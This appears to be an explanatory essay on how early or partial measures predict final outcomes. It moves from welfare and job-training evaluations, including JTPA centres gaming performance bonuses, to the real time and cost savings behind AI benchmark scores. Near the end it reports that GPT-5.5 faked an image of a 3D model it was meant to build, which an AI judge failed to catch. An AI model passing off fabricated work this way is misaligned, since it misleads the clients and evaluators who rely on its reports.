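The measure also excluded the income of other people in the home. In the NEWWS survey at the end of the fifth year, about 55 per cent of control-group members in Grand Rapids, Portland and Riverside lived with someone who had an income, as did about 40 per cent in Atlanta. Many families were therefore better off than the records suggested. But the programmes hardly changed these shares, so the omission probably affected the measured level of income more than the difference between the groups.

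Surveys could fill some of these gaps. The two-year NEWWS survey measured people's income and took account of tax credits and child-care costs. None of the programmes had a significant effect on this broader measure.

For some of the supplement programmes, however, surveys and official records gave different results. Records for a group of long-term recipients in MFIP's incentives-only version showed a gain of $109 a month in earnings and benefits, but a survey of the same people about the same kinds of income showed a gain of only $12. The control group reported more income than the records showed, and the programme group reported less. Grogger and colleagues suspect that the two groups reported their income differently, but if the survey answers were right, most of the gain disappears.

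In Vermont, by contrast, state records showed no gain in income from the incentives-only version, but a survey after three and a half years found household income $145 a month higher than in the control group. The survey counted the earnings of other people in the home. These were higher in the programme group, though that difference could be due to chance.

### What the averages hid

An average effect near zero can mean that a programme changed little for anyone, or that some families gained while others lost. In Atlanta, both NEWWS programmes raised the five-year income of high-school graduates by about $1,500 to $2,000 and had almost no effect on the income of non-graduates. Several NEWWS programmes also slightly increased the share of people with incomes below half the poverty line after two years, although average income changed little.

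A Wisconsin study that Grogger and colleagues describe compared families' incomes before and after they left welfare. Nearly two-thirds of the mothers earned more in the year after leaving, but only one-third had more income from earnings and benefits combined. Many mothers whose earnings rose were therefore still worse off, at least by this measure. The study had no control group, so it cannot show what welfare reform caused.

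In Connecticut, Bloom and Michalopoulos found signs that some families lost income in the third year while others gained, although the average was a gain of $175. The programme's rules gave people different incentives. A mother who would otherwise have stayed at home could now take a job and keep her grant. One who would have earned too much for AFDC but less than the poverty line could collect a full grant without changing how she worked. One who would have earned slightly more than the poverty line might be better off cutting her hours.

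Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes examined these differences in *What Mean Impacts Miss* (2006). They ranked the people in each group by earnings and compared the groups at each point in the ranking, such as the median. Before the time limit took effect, they found that the programme group's earnings were no different in the lower part of the ranking, higher around the upper middle and lower near the top. Looking only at the average gain in earnings would miss both the people whose earnings did not change and the apparent cut in work among the highest earners.

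This method compares whole groups and does not follow individuals, so if two women swapped places in the ranking, it would show no change. It therefore cannot identify which women gained or lost, but it does show that Jobs First did not change everyone's earnings by the same amount.

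## When an early measure predicts the final outcome

Within weeks, a welfare office can count how many people have found jobs, but the NEWWS researchers had to wait five years for their full income results. Statisticians call an early or cheap measure a *surrogate* when it stands in for the final outcome. Doctors testing a cancer drug, for example, often measure whether tumours shrink, because it would take years to see whether patients live longer.

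A surrogate can correlate with the final outcome and still be a poor predictor of a treatment's effect on that outcome. In Los Angeles, for example, mothers with steady full-time jobs were much better off than mothers on welfare, but the programme barely raised average income.

### What a valid surrogate has to do

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, apply to social programmes. Suppose a researcher knows a person's background and the value of the surrogate. If the surrogate is valid, learning whether that person received the treatment adds nothing to the researcher's prediction of the final outcome. For averages, this means that at every value *s* of the surrogate, among people with the same background:

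average outcome (treated, surrogate = *s*) = average outcome (untreated, surrogate = *s*)

If cancer patients whose tumours all shrank by a third live equally long on average whether or not they took a new drug, tumour size captures the drug's whole effect on survival. But if those who took the drug die sooner, perhaps because it damages the heart, a trial that measured only tumours would overrate it.

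The test can also fail without such a side effect, when a programme affects income only through jobs. Suppose energetic mothers find jobs more easily and also earn more in them. Most workers in the control group will then be energetic. If the programme also pushes less energetic mothers into work, its workers will earn less on average than the control group's workers, so having a job will predict a lower income in the programme group than in the control group.

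Researchers can check the condition directly if they have data on the treatment, the surrogate and the final outcome for the same people. They seldom have all three when they most need a surrogate, because the final outcome is still years away.

### Why jobs fail the test for income

A work requirement could affect a family's income in at least three ways:

- programme → job → earnings → income
- programme → job → earnings → smaller grant → income
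- programme → sanction or closed case → smaller grant → income

The loss of benefits that follows a rise in earnings does not by itself break Prentice's rule. Under the ordinary AFDC formula, two mothers with the same earnings, family size and time in work were due the same grant, whichever group the lottery had put them in. Earnings would then be a valid surrogate for income, even though an extra $100 of earnings would add only a few dollars to it. A researcher could predict that small gain correctly by using the formula, but would overestimate it by assuming that the family kept the full $100.

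Sanctions break the rule. A jobless mother in the programme group might lose part of her grant for missing a job-search class, while one in the control group would keep all of hers. Their employment records are the same, but the programme has made their incomes different.

Minnesota's MFIP supplemented earnings by letting working mothers keep more of their benefits than the old rules did. A mother in the program could therefore have a higher income than one with the same job and wage under the old rules. Predicting a mother's income required knowing which group she was in, as well as her job and wage.

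A simple count of jobs also gives a month of part-time work the same weight as a year of full-time work, and it leaves out any rise in pay among people who would have worked anyway.

### Paying training centres for job placements

The federal government nevertheless used jobs and wages to judge another large programme. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 paid for classroom training, job-search help and subsidised work at private firms. People with low incomes could apply to any of more than 600 local centres, and nobody had to take part.

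Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, describe how the centres earned bonuses. The federal government chose the main measures and set a target for each. The measures always included the share of participants in work, either when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and the average wage of those who had jobs. A formula let states adjust the targets for the local economy and the kinds of people a centre served. States decided how to reward success. A centre that did well could add as much as 20 to 30 per cent to its regular budget and could spend this money more freely than its other funds.

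Congress wanted the programme to raise people's earnings above what they would have earned without it, but the bonuses rewarded outcome levels instead of this impact. There were practical reasons for this. An impact study takes years and costs far more than calculating averages, and assigning people by lottery is politically awkward. *Truly Making a Difference*, by a former staff member of the US Department of Labor, accepts that managers have to monitor their programmes by outcome levels because they rarely have a control group, but argues that decisions about funding and programme design should depend more on impacts.

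Some of the changes centres made in response to the bonuses helped nobody find work. *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) reports that some centres waited until people had found a job before enrolling them in job-search help or on-the-job training. Centres also kept jobless participants in job clubs that did not lead to jobs, and released unsuccessful trainees on the accounting dates that would hurt the centres' records least.

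In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke tested whether such timing was harmless bookkeeping or also took staff time and other resources away from useful work. They concluded that it harmed the organisation's real goal.

Critics worried most about *cream skimming*, in which staff choose the applicants most likely to do well on the performance measures. A centre that does this uses its budget well if the people with the best job prospects also gain the most from training, but it wastes money if they would have found the same jobs anyway.

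### Placements and impacts in 43 subgroups

The National JTPA Study, an experiment at 16 of the centres, made it possible to check this. A lottery divided accepted applicants into a group that could use the programme and a control group that the centres had to turn away for 18 months. Interviewers asked both groups about their jobs and earnings after about 18 months, and asked a smaller sample again after about 30 months.

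*Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) used these data to test the official measures. No experiment can show the impact on one person, because nobody is in both groups at once. So the researchers sorted the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by race, age, education, marital status, time since their last job, receipt of AFDC, receipt of Food Stamps, and training centre. A person with complete records belonged to eight of them.

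For each subgroup they calculated the programme's impact on earnings and employment, adjusted for the roughly four in ten people who never enrolled. They also calculated the subgroup's average on each of four performance measures. Then they fitted a line through the subgroups to see whether those with better scores had larger impacts. The table gives the results for earnings over 18 months.

| Difference between subgroups in the performance measure | Difference in impact, women | R², women | Difference in impact, men | R², men |
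|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 more in hourly wage at exit | −$578 | 0.08 | +$465 | 0.03 |
| $1 more in weekly earnings after 13 weeks | −$4 | 0.00 | +$7 | 0.02 |
| 10 percentage points more in work at exit | −$12 | 0.00 | +$254 | 0.08 |
| 10 percentage points more in work after 13 weeks | +$151 | 0.02 | +$258 | 0.03 |

(R² is the share of the variation in impacts that the measure accounts for, from 0 to 1. Wages and weekly earnings cover only people with jobs.)

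Among women, each extra dollar of hourly wage at exit went with a $578 smaller earnings gain. A centre that filled its places with women likely to leave for well-paid jobs would have scored well and, if anything, raised earnings less. The result is only weakly significant, and wages accounted for just 8 per cent of the variation between subgroups. But it fits a wider pattern in the researchers' comparisons of the four measures with impacts on earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. In 15 of the 16 comparisons for women, a better score went with a smaller impact, though only three of the 15 were statistically significant even by the loosest standard.

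The measures predicted impacts somewhat better for men. In three of eight comparisons, subgroups with more men in work at exit or 13 weeks later had significantly larger impacts, again by the loosest standard. But in a fourth, subgroups with more men in work at exit had significantly smaller gains in employment over 30 months. With this many comparisons, a few such results could be due to chance.

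Waiting 13 weeks to measure people's jobs generally made the predictions worse. Heckman and colleagues suggest that early results from a training programme can mislead because people who go on to further study earn less for a while and more later.

The low R² figures somewhat exaggerate how poorly the early measure predicts the final outcome. Each subgroup's impact is a rough estimate, and random error in these estimates would lower R² even if the true link were strong. Random error would not explain why so many of the women's results are in the wrong direction. However, the 16 comparisons use the same women and overlapping outcomes, so they are not 16 separate pieces of evidence.

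The researchers also compared the two groups at each rank of earnings, as Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes did in Connecticut, but with the added assumption that a person would hold the same rank with or without the programme. The estimated effect on women's earnings over 18 months was zero for the lowest fifth, who earned nothing in either group, and about $800 for nearly everyone above them, with larger gains only in the top tenth. If that is right, a centre would have gained or lost little by choosing among the women above the lowest fifth. Fears about cream skimming were probably overstated, but the performance measures were also poor guides to where the programme did most good.

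### Other studies of the same question

Heckman and colleagues found six other studies that compared early outcome levels with later impacts. Four agreed with their result. One, by Burghardt and Schochet, divided the centres of Job Corps, a national programme for disadvantaged young people, into high, medium and low performers by their official ratings. The ratings had no consistent relation to the centres' impacts. Another of the four, by Barnow, is not independent confirmation because it used data from the same JTPA experiment.

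The other two studies had mixed results. In Zornitsky and colleagues' study of a program that trained AFDC recipients as home health aides, participants' employment and earnings soon after leaving did predict the program's impact on earnings. Heckman and colleagues point out that this program gave similar people the same training for one occupation, whereas JTPA offered many services to many kinds of people.

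Friedlander's study is closest to the welfare experiments because it covered mandatory programmes in San Diego, Baltimore, Virginia, Arkansas and Cook County, Illinois. In most of them, early employment was associated with larger earnings gains but not with larger welfare savings.

### What the JTPA comparison could not test

The 16 centres had volunteered, so they may not represent the other 600, although the two groups were similar on average. The experiment also covered only people the centres had accepted. In Corpus Christi, Texas, only about a third of applicants reached the lottery. If staff had already picked people likely to find jobs quickly, the link between scores and impacts could have been quite different among all applicants.

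The comparison also could not show whether the bonuses made staff work harder. If extra effort had raised every participant's earnings by $100, the slope of the line would not have changed. The performance system could therefore have done some good even though its measures did not identify the people whom training helped most.

It could also have done harm that the comparison would miss. Heckman and colleagues give an invented example with two groups of trainees and two services:

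| | Impact | Performance score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, classroom training | 100 | 20 |
| Group A, job search | 40 | 40 |
| Group B, classroom training | 30 | 10 |
| Group B, job search | 40 | 40 |

Staff would send group A to classes and group B to job search if they wanted the largest impacts, but would send everyone to job search if they wanted the best scores. If the groups were the same size, switching to the second plan would raise the average score from 30 to 40 and lower the average impact from 70 to 40. A researcher who arrived after the switch would see identical scores and identical impacts in the two groups, and no sign that the average impact had fallen.

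An early measure is more likely to become a worse guide to the final outcome once staff are rewarded for raising it, because they may find ways to do so that do not help participants.

### Six quarters of data, nine years of employment

Early measures did much better in a study of GAIN, the California programme whose results varied so much between counties. Athey and colleagues combined several early outcomes into a *surrogate index*, which is a prediction of each person's final outcome. The method has three steps:

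1. In data on people whose final outcome is already known, estimate how well each early outcome predicts it.
2. Use those estimates to predict the final outcome of everyone in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the programme group's.

Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Older records show that, with the other score held constant, each point in maths goes with $100 more in adult earnings a year and each point in reading with $150 more. The predicted effect of smaller classes on earnings is:

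4 × $100 + 2 × $150 = $700

Several surrogates can capture more of a treatment's effects than one can. Smaller classes might improve maths, language and social skills, but a maths test alone would miss most of that. Athey and colleagues give another example, from advertising. In past data, people who click on an advertisement may be more likely to buy the product. But a misleading advertisement can raise clicks without making anybody want the product. Also measuring how long people stay on the website would help expose the problem.

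The index is accurate if three conditions hold. The treatment and control groups must be similar, as a lottery ensures. The early outcomes together must pass Prentice's test. The link between early and final outcomes must be the same in the older data as in the new experiment, a condition Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. Comparability would fail if, for instance, employers had stopped paying more for good maths scores. It could fail in the same way for a test score carried over from one AI system to the next.

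To test the method, they treated Riverside County as if it were a new experiment with unknown long-run results. They had records for 4,405 people in its programme group and 1,040 in its control group. To learn how early outcomes predicted later ones, they used records for 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in GAIN. The early outcomes were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each quarter after the lottery.

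Over nine years, Riverside's programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The table compares the index with a simpler forecast that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
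| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the simple forecast was nearly twice the true nine-year effect, while the index was almost exactly right. Riverside moved many people into work quickly, but much of its lead over the control group disappeared over the years. The index allowed for this because the records from the other counties showed how often people with a given early work history were still employed later. It was nearly as accurate for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the actual gain was $249.

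One quarter of data was not enough to predict the final outcome. An evaluator who used the index after three months would have predicted an effect of about 1 point and might have recommended closing the programme.

### Did the conditions hold?

Athey and colleagues could test their assumptions because they had the long-run results. When they used one quarter of data, later employment in Riverside's programme group was about 5 percentage points higher than among control-group members with the same early record and background, so the early outcomes had missed part of the programme's effect. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points and could easily have been chance, so the surrogates passed the test.

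Comparability failed when tested with six quarters of data. Later employment in Riverside was about 1 percentage point lower than among people in the other counties with the same early record and background, a gap too large to put down to chance. The forecast may still have been accurate because a shortfall that is the same in Riverside's programme and control groups cancels out in the difference between them. In a county where the shortfall affected mainly the programme group, it would not cancel out, and the forecast would be wrong.

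Without these assumptions, we can infer very little about the following years from six quarters of data. If Prentice's condition might fail to any degree, the nine-year effect could be anywhere from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. If comparability might fail to any degree, the range runs from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a way to calculate how wrong a forecast could be if the treatment and the final outcome are still linked after accounting for the surrogates.

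The method also appears to make estimates more precise. The published paper's abstract reports a standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance between samples, 35 per cent smaller than that of the direct nine-year estimate. This matches an earlier version, *The Surrogate Index* by Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in which the standard error fell from 1.1 to 0.7 percentage points. That version used only employment data and learned the link between early and later work from Riverside's own programme group. The published version's tables show a larger fall, from 1.2 to 0.6 points, for the index with six quarters of data.

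Discarding seven and a half years of data can make an estimate more precise. People lose and find jobs for many reasons unrelated to a programme they joined years before, and these later changes add noise. If the first six quarters capture everything the programme did, a researcher can leave that noise out. But the smaller standard error does not account for the chance that this condition is false. If a programme had effects that appeared only in the fifth year, the index would miss them, and its estimate would be wrong despite the small standard error.

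In the 2019 version, the researchers also applied the Riverside index to the other three counties. It correctly predicted small long-run effects in Los Angeles, and effects in Alameda and San Diego that fell between those in Los Angeles and Riverside. This is encouraging, but all four counties ran versions of one programme in one state in the same years. Athey and colleagues recommend testing such indexes on many programmes and keeping a public library of those that work.

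### Why early jobs failed in one study and worked in the other

The JTPA measures and the surrogate index both used people's early jobs and earnings. The main difference is that JTPA judged centres by outcome levels, while Athey and colleagues started from early impacts. A centre may have a high placement rate mainly because it served people with good prospects.

In the second-year results that Bloom and Michalopoulos published for 20 mandatory programmes, the share of the programme group in work was almost uncorrelated with the programme's impact on that share (−0.02). In Columbus, 65 per cent of the programme group worked during the year, but both versions of the programme had raised the share by only about 2 percentage points. Riverside GAIN had raised the share by 15.8 points, although only 49 per cent worked. Differences between local economies account for some of this mismatch, and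 JTPA tried to adjust its targets for them.

Measuring early impacts is still not enough to predict the final outcome, since the simple forecast for Riverside also started from an early impact and was far too high. The index improved on that forecast by using evidence about how early work leads to later work.

The GAIN study also had an easier task than predicting income. Athey and colleagues used early employment, earnings and welfare receipt to predict later employment and earnings, but they did not try to predict families' income after their benefits changed. Even if the index correctly predicted that a programme would keep people in work for nine years, their income might not change.

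### From earnings gains to income gains

The same 20 programmes allow a rough test of whether earnings can stand in for income. The following regression is a new calculation from the second-year impacts in Bloom and Michalopoulos's tables. It treats each programme as one point, whatever its size, and finds the straight line that best predicts the impact on annual income from the impact on annual earnings:

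predicted income impact = −$352 + 0.71 × earnings impact

Programmes that raised earnings more tended to raise income more, and differences in earnings impacts account for a little under half of the variation in income impacts (R² = 0.44). According to the fitted line, however, a programme had to raise earnings by about $495 a year before families gained any income. The line predicts that family income would fall under a programme that had no effect on earnings, which fits the evidence that some people lost benefits through sanctions or left welfare without finding a job.

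The predictions are loose, with a typical error of about $335. Three programmes raised earnings by almost the same amount:

| Programme | Earnings impact | Predicted income impact | Actual income impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | +$419 | −$54 | +$100 |
| Columbus, separate caseworkers | +$421 | −$53 | −$2 |
| Grand Rapids, job search first | +$421 | −$53 | −$443 |

Even this modest fit overstates how well earnings gains predict income gains, because earnings are part of income. If chance makes a programme's estimated earnings gain too high, it makes the estimated income gain too high as well, so the two appear to move together. A stricter test is to use the earnings gain to predict only the change in the rest of income, mostly welfare and Food Stamps. This part of income fell by about 29 cents for each extra dollar of earnings, and the R² drops to 0.12. The earnings gain was therefore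 a poor predictor of how much families would lose in benefits.

Butte County's small programme also has a large influence on the line. Without it, the slope falls from 0.71 to 0.44 and the R² from 0.44 to 0.30. Butte has the same weight here as the Los Angeles Jobs-First study, which had about 18 times as many people. The 20 points are also not fully independent, because the paired programmes in Atlanta, Grand Rapids and Columbus share control groups.

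Employment, which offices could count most easily, predicted average income less well than earnings did. Each additional percentage point in the share of people who worked was associated with about $33 more in average income, and the R² was only 0.10.

All 20 programmes kept the same benefit formula as the control group's. Minnesota's MFIP changed the formula, and the line predicts its effect on income poorly. The version of MFIP with only the new benefit rules lowered average earnings by $200 in the second year, so the line predicts an income loss of $494, but income rose by $960. The error of $1,454 is more than four times the typical error for the other programmes.

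None of the 20 programmes had lowered earnings, so the line may not apply to one that did. But the full version of MFIP raised earnings by $865, well within the range of the 20 programmes, and its income gain was $1,439, compared with the $263 the line predicts. In both cases, the relationship between earnings and income was different because Minnesota had changed the rules that produced it. Including more programmes under the old rules would have made the line more precise but no better at predicting Minnesota's results.

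## What has to be subtracted from an AI system's task score

The welfare evaluators had to subtract lost benefits from extra earnings to tell whether a family had gained. Someone who hands a task to an AI system must likewise subtract the time she spends writing instructions, checking the result and redoing failed work. This time varies by task, so someone has to measure it.

Suppose she needs *h* minutes to do the task unaided. With the AI she spends *g* minutes on instructions and *r* minutes on review, and the result is good enough with probability *p*. If it isn't, she throws it away and does the task herself. Her expected time with the AI is:

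g + r + (1 − p)h

This is shorter than *h* only if:

p > (g + r) / h

A task score is at best an estimate of *p*, the AI's chance of success. If a one-hour task needs 5 minutes of instructions and 15 minutes of review, and the AI succeeds half the time, the expected time is 5 + 15 + 30 = 50 minutes. The AI's successes save an average of 30 minutes per task, but instructions and review take up 20 of them. If review takes 30 minutes instead of 15, the total rises to 65 minutes and the worker would be faster alone, although the AI's score is the same. The success rate needed to break even rises from 33 to 58 per cent.

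She will also miss some errors. Suppose that in 5 per cent of all tasks she accepts work with a mistake that later takes 120 minutes to fix. That raises the average by 6 minutes, to 56 minutes with quick review and 71 with slow review.

A better model saves the same amount of time in both cases. Each 10-percentage-point increase in *p* saves 6 minutes, a tenth of the time she would need to redo the task, so raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the two totals to 44 and 59 minutes. Using the model for the task that is slow to review now saves her one minute compared with doing it herself.

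### Checking only some of the work

She could save more by reviewing only a sample of the results, but then some failures get through. Suppose each of these also costs 120 minutes. Reviewing a result takes *r* minutes and catches a failure with probability 1 − p. Each catch saves 60 minutes, because she redoes the task in an hour instead of spending two hours on repairs later. Writing *L* for the cost of a failure that gets through, review is worth the time if:

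r < (1 − p)(L − h)

The right-hand side is 30 minutes when *p* is 0.5, 18 minutes when *p* is 0.7 and 3 minutes when *p* is 0.95. The table gives the expected total for the one-hour task, including the 6 minutes for errors that review would miss.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result reviewed, 15 minutes each | 56 | 44 | 29 |
| One result in five reviewed, 15 minutes each | 68 | 46 | 19 |
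| Every result reviewed, 30 minutes each | 71 | 59 | 44 |
| One result in five reviewed, 30 minutes each | 71 | 49 | 22 |

At a success rate of 0.7, checking only a sample of results saves time if review is slow but wastes it if review is quick. At 0.95, it saves time either way. A higher score therefore reduces the number of failures to redo and can also save time by letting people stop checking every result. The score at which they can stop depends on how much time a failure wastes. If a failure wasted ten hours instead of two, a 15-minute review of every result would still be worthwhile at 0.95.

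### From 90 times faster to 12 per cent faster

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 per cent of the time.

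The professionals estimated that they needed an average of 404 minutes per task, and other experts checked their estimates. Reviewing an AI's attempt took 109 minutes, based on the time graders spent when they first judged a task. For *p*, the researchers used the share of comparisons that the model won outright. In place of *g*, they used the model's running time, so the calculation leaves out the time spent writing the instructions.

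| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, running time only | Speed-up after review and redoing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task. With 109 minutes of review and 61 per cent of 404 minutes for the failures, the total is about 360 minutes, a saving of 44. At these review times, a model had to win roughly 28 per cent of comparisons to save any time. GPT-4o, the fastest of the four, won far fewer and would have made the experts slower.

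Some of the assumptions count against the models. A draw is treated as a failure, and so is work that an expert could have used but liked less than the professional's. When other experts reviewed tasks where GPT-5's work had lost, they rated only about 29 per cent of its attempts as bad or catastrophic. If those were the only ones that needed redoing, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes, less than half the unaided time. The definition of success therefore matters more here than the difference between GPT-5 and o3.

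Other assumptions favour the models, including that review catches every failure and that a catastrophic mistake does no more damage than an ordinary one. About 3 per cent of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. The tasks also came with all the background the model needed. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. At work, someone has to take the time to supply that context. A fairer comparison would also count the time spent reviewing human work, since a supervisor often checks a professional's work too.

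Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the speed-up when the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. GPT-5's rises to 1.39, while GPT-4o's falls to 0.46 because the expert has to review so many bad attempts. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but if a model fails at some tasks every time, the expert could keep reviewing attempts forever.

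*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes performance as rising roughly linearly over time, so later models should save more time than GPT-5 did. But if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each attempt, even a model that won every comparison would make the work only about 3.6 times faster.

### The price of a correct answer

Another way to make scores more informative is to divide cost by success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of getting one correct answer from a model as:

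cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt is correct

If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds one time in four, a correct answer takes four attempts on average and so costs 40 cents. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. Erol and colleagues compare this cost with the price of hiring an expert, whom they assume to be nearly always right, and use the lower of the two for each problem.

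Measuring cost per correct answer changes which model looks best. On two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 400 times less per correct answer than OpenAI's o1, a model built for long reasoning. On problems from a hard school mathematics competition, o1 cost less. The average cost of a solution was $2.85 when o1 and a human expert were available, compared with $15.33 when Llama was the only AI available alongside the expert. The lowest available cost on hard mathematics roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Taking a majority vote over many attempts and having a model revise its own answer are common ways to raise scores, but they rarely improved accuracy enough to justify their cost.

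But cost-of-pass covers only the AI's attempts, not the cost of finding out which attempt is correct. On a mathematics benchmark, checking against an answer key is free, but in most work someone has to review the output. In GDPval, one GPT-5 attempt cost about 76 cents, so at a win rate of 39 per cent its cost-of-pass was about $1.95. Patwardhan and colleagues put the reviewer's time at $86 per attempt. Including it raises the cost of an acceptable result to about $222, which is still below the $361 for a professional's work but more than a hundred times the cost-of-pass.

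Few evaluations count costs of either kind. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Of these papers, 83 per cent used technical measures such as accuracy or speed, 30 per cent used economic ones, and only 5 per cent followed a system over time. The imbalance is large, though the figures are rough because the review's separate percentages for academic and industry papers are hard to reconcile with the totals.

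### Tests passed and code accepted

In software, automated tests do some of the reviewing at almost no cost. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The AI writes a fix, which passes if the project's tests succeed afterwards. On a real project, a maintainer would then read the fix and decide whether to merge it into the shared code.

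METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written fixes as they would in real life. The fixes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and 265 of them had passed the tests. To check the maintainers' consistency, METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a fix, and they accepted only 68 per cent of the human ones.

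About 56 per cent of the AI attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21 per cent. METR then divided the maintainers' rate by 0.68, so that an AI would score 100 per cent if maintainers accepted its fixes as often as human ones. That narrows the gap from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after the adjustment, about half the fixes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. The adjusted figure is better for comparing AI code with human code, while the unadjusted figure is closer to how often a first attempt will get through review.

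The maintainers rejected some fixes because of style or because the code ignored the project's conventions. Other fixes passed the tests but broke something else or failed to solve the original problem. The newer Claude models made fewer of these serious mistakes, and more of their rejections were for poor code quality.

Whether an AI saves time can depend on whether its success rate is 56 per cent or 32 per cent, which is METR's adjusted acceptance rate. On the invented one-hour task with 15 minutes of review, and leaving missed errors aside, an AI would save about 14 minutes at 56 per cent and lose about a minute at 32 per cent. The estimated loss is too pessimistic for fixes that need only tidying, because nobody would rewrite those from scratch. METR also gave the models one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise the code after a maintainer's comments. METR expects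 that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

Tests can also be too strict. In a discussion of flawed coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR checked for this by showing the maintainers 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. Only one of the 27 problems had a fix that the tests rejected but a maintainer would have merged. On this benchmark, at least, most of the errors favoured the AI.

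METR found weaker evidence that the gap was widening, with test scores rising about 10 percentage points a year faster than acceptance. That difference was marginally significant. It shrank to about 4 points, which could easily be due to chance, when METR left out GPT-5, the only model that had not led the benchmark when it was released. The study covers short fixes, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, and much stronger models have appeared since. Comparing these results with an earlier comparison does not show a trend either, because in that one METR's own staff judged a single model's work on 18 tasks whose human solutions ran to more than 500 lines.

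### Judging whole paid projects

A score for part of a task is even harder to use in the formula than a test result. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither their successors nor any of four other models reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Finishing work that meets two-thirds of the requirements might take a few minutes or most of a day.

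The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids partial scores by measuring whether a customer would accept the finished job. Its 240 freelance projects came mostly from people who had done the work for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half had cost $200 or less. An AI agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

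In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7 per cent, although it had won 39 per cent of its comparisons on GDPval. In both tests, human judges compared the AI's work with a professional's. But GDPval's tasks were shorter and came with fuller instructions, and the freelance projects included far more design, 3D modelling and video. Many failures were basic. Nearly 18 per cent of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, and 36 per cent were incomplete, including a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

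Success rates have risen quickly since then. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent within eight months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* put Fable 5.2 at 41.3 per cent. Better models account for only part of the rise. For the Fable 5 tests, the Center gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised drafts until it accepted one or the budget ran out.

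The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match their verdicts on earlier models. The judge ranked newer models in the right order, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects when humans accepted 6.3 per cent, bringing back much of the overstatement that human review was meant to remove. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model. Catching this required opening the 3D model, and AI judges are still poor at operating the software needed to do that.

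A success rate on whole projects is much closer to the *p* that a client needs, but she must still subtract costs. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, it would have saved a client about $100 in freelancers' fees on an average project, which is less than that limit. If Fable 5.2 needed no larger a budget, it would save her about $260 at its success rate of 41.3 per cent. Both estimates assume that the projects an AI completes are as valuable as the rest, but in 2025 the 2.5 per cent of projects that Manus completed made up only 1.2 per cent of the total value.

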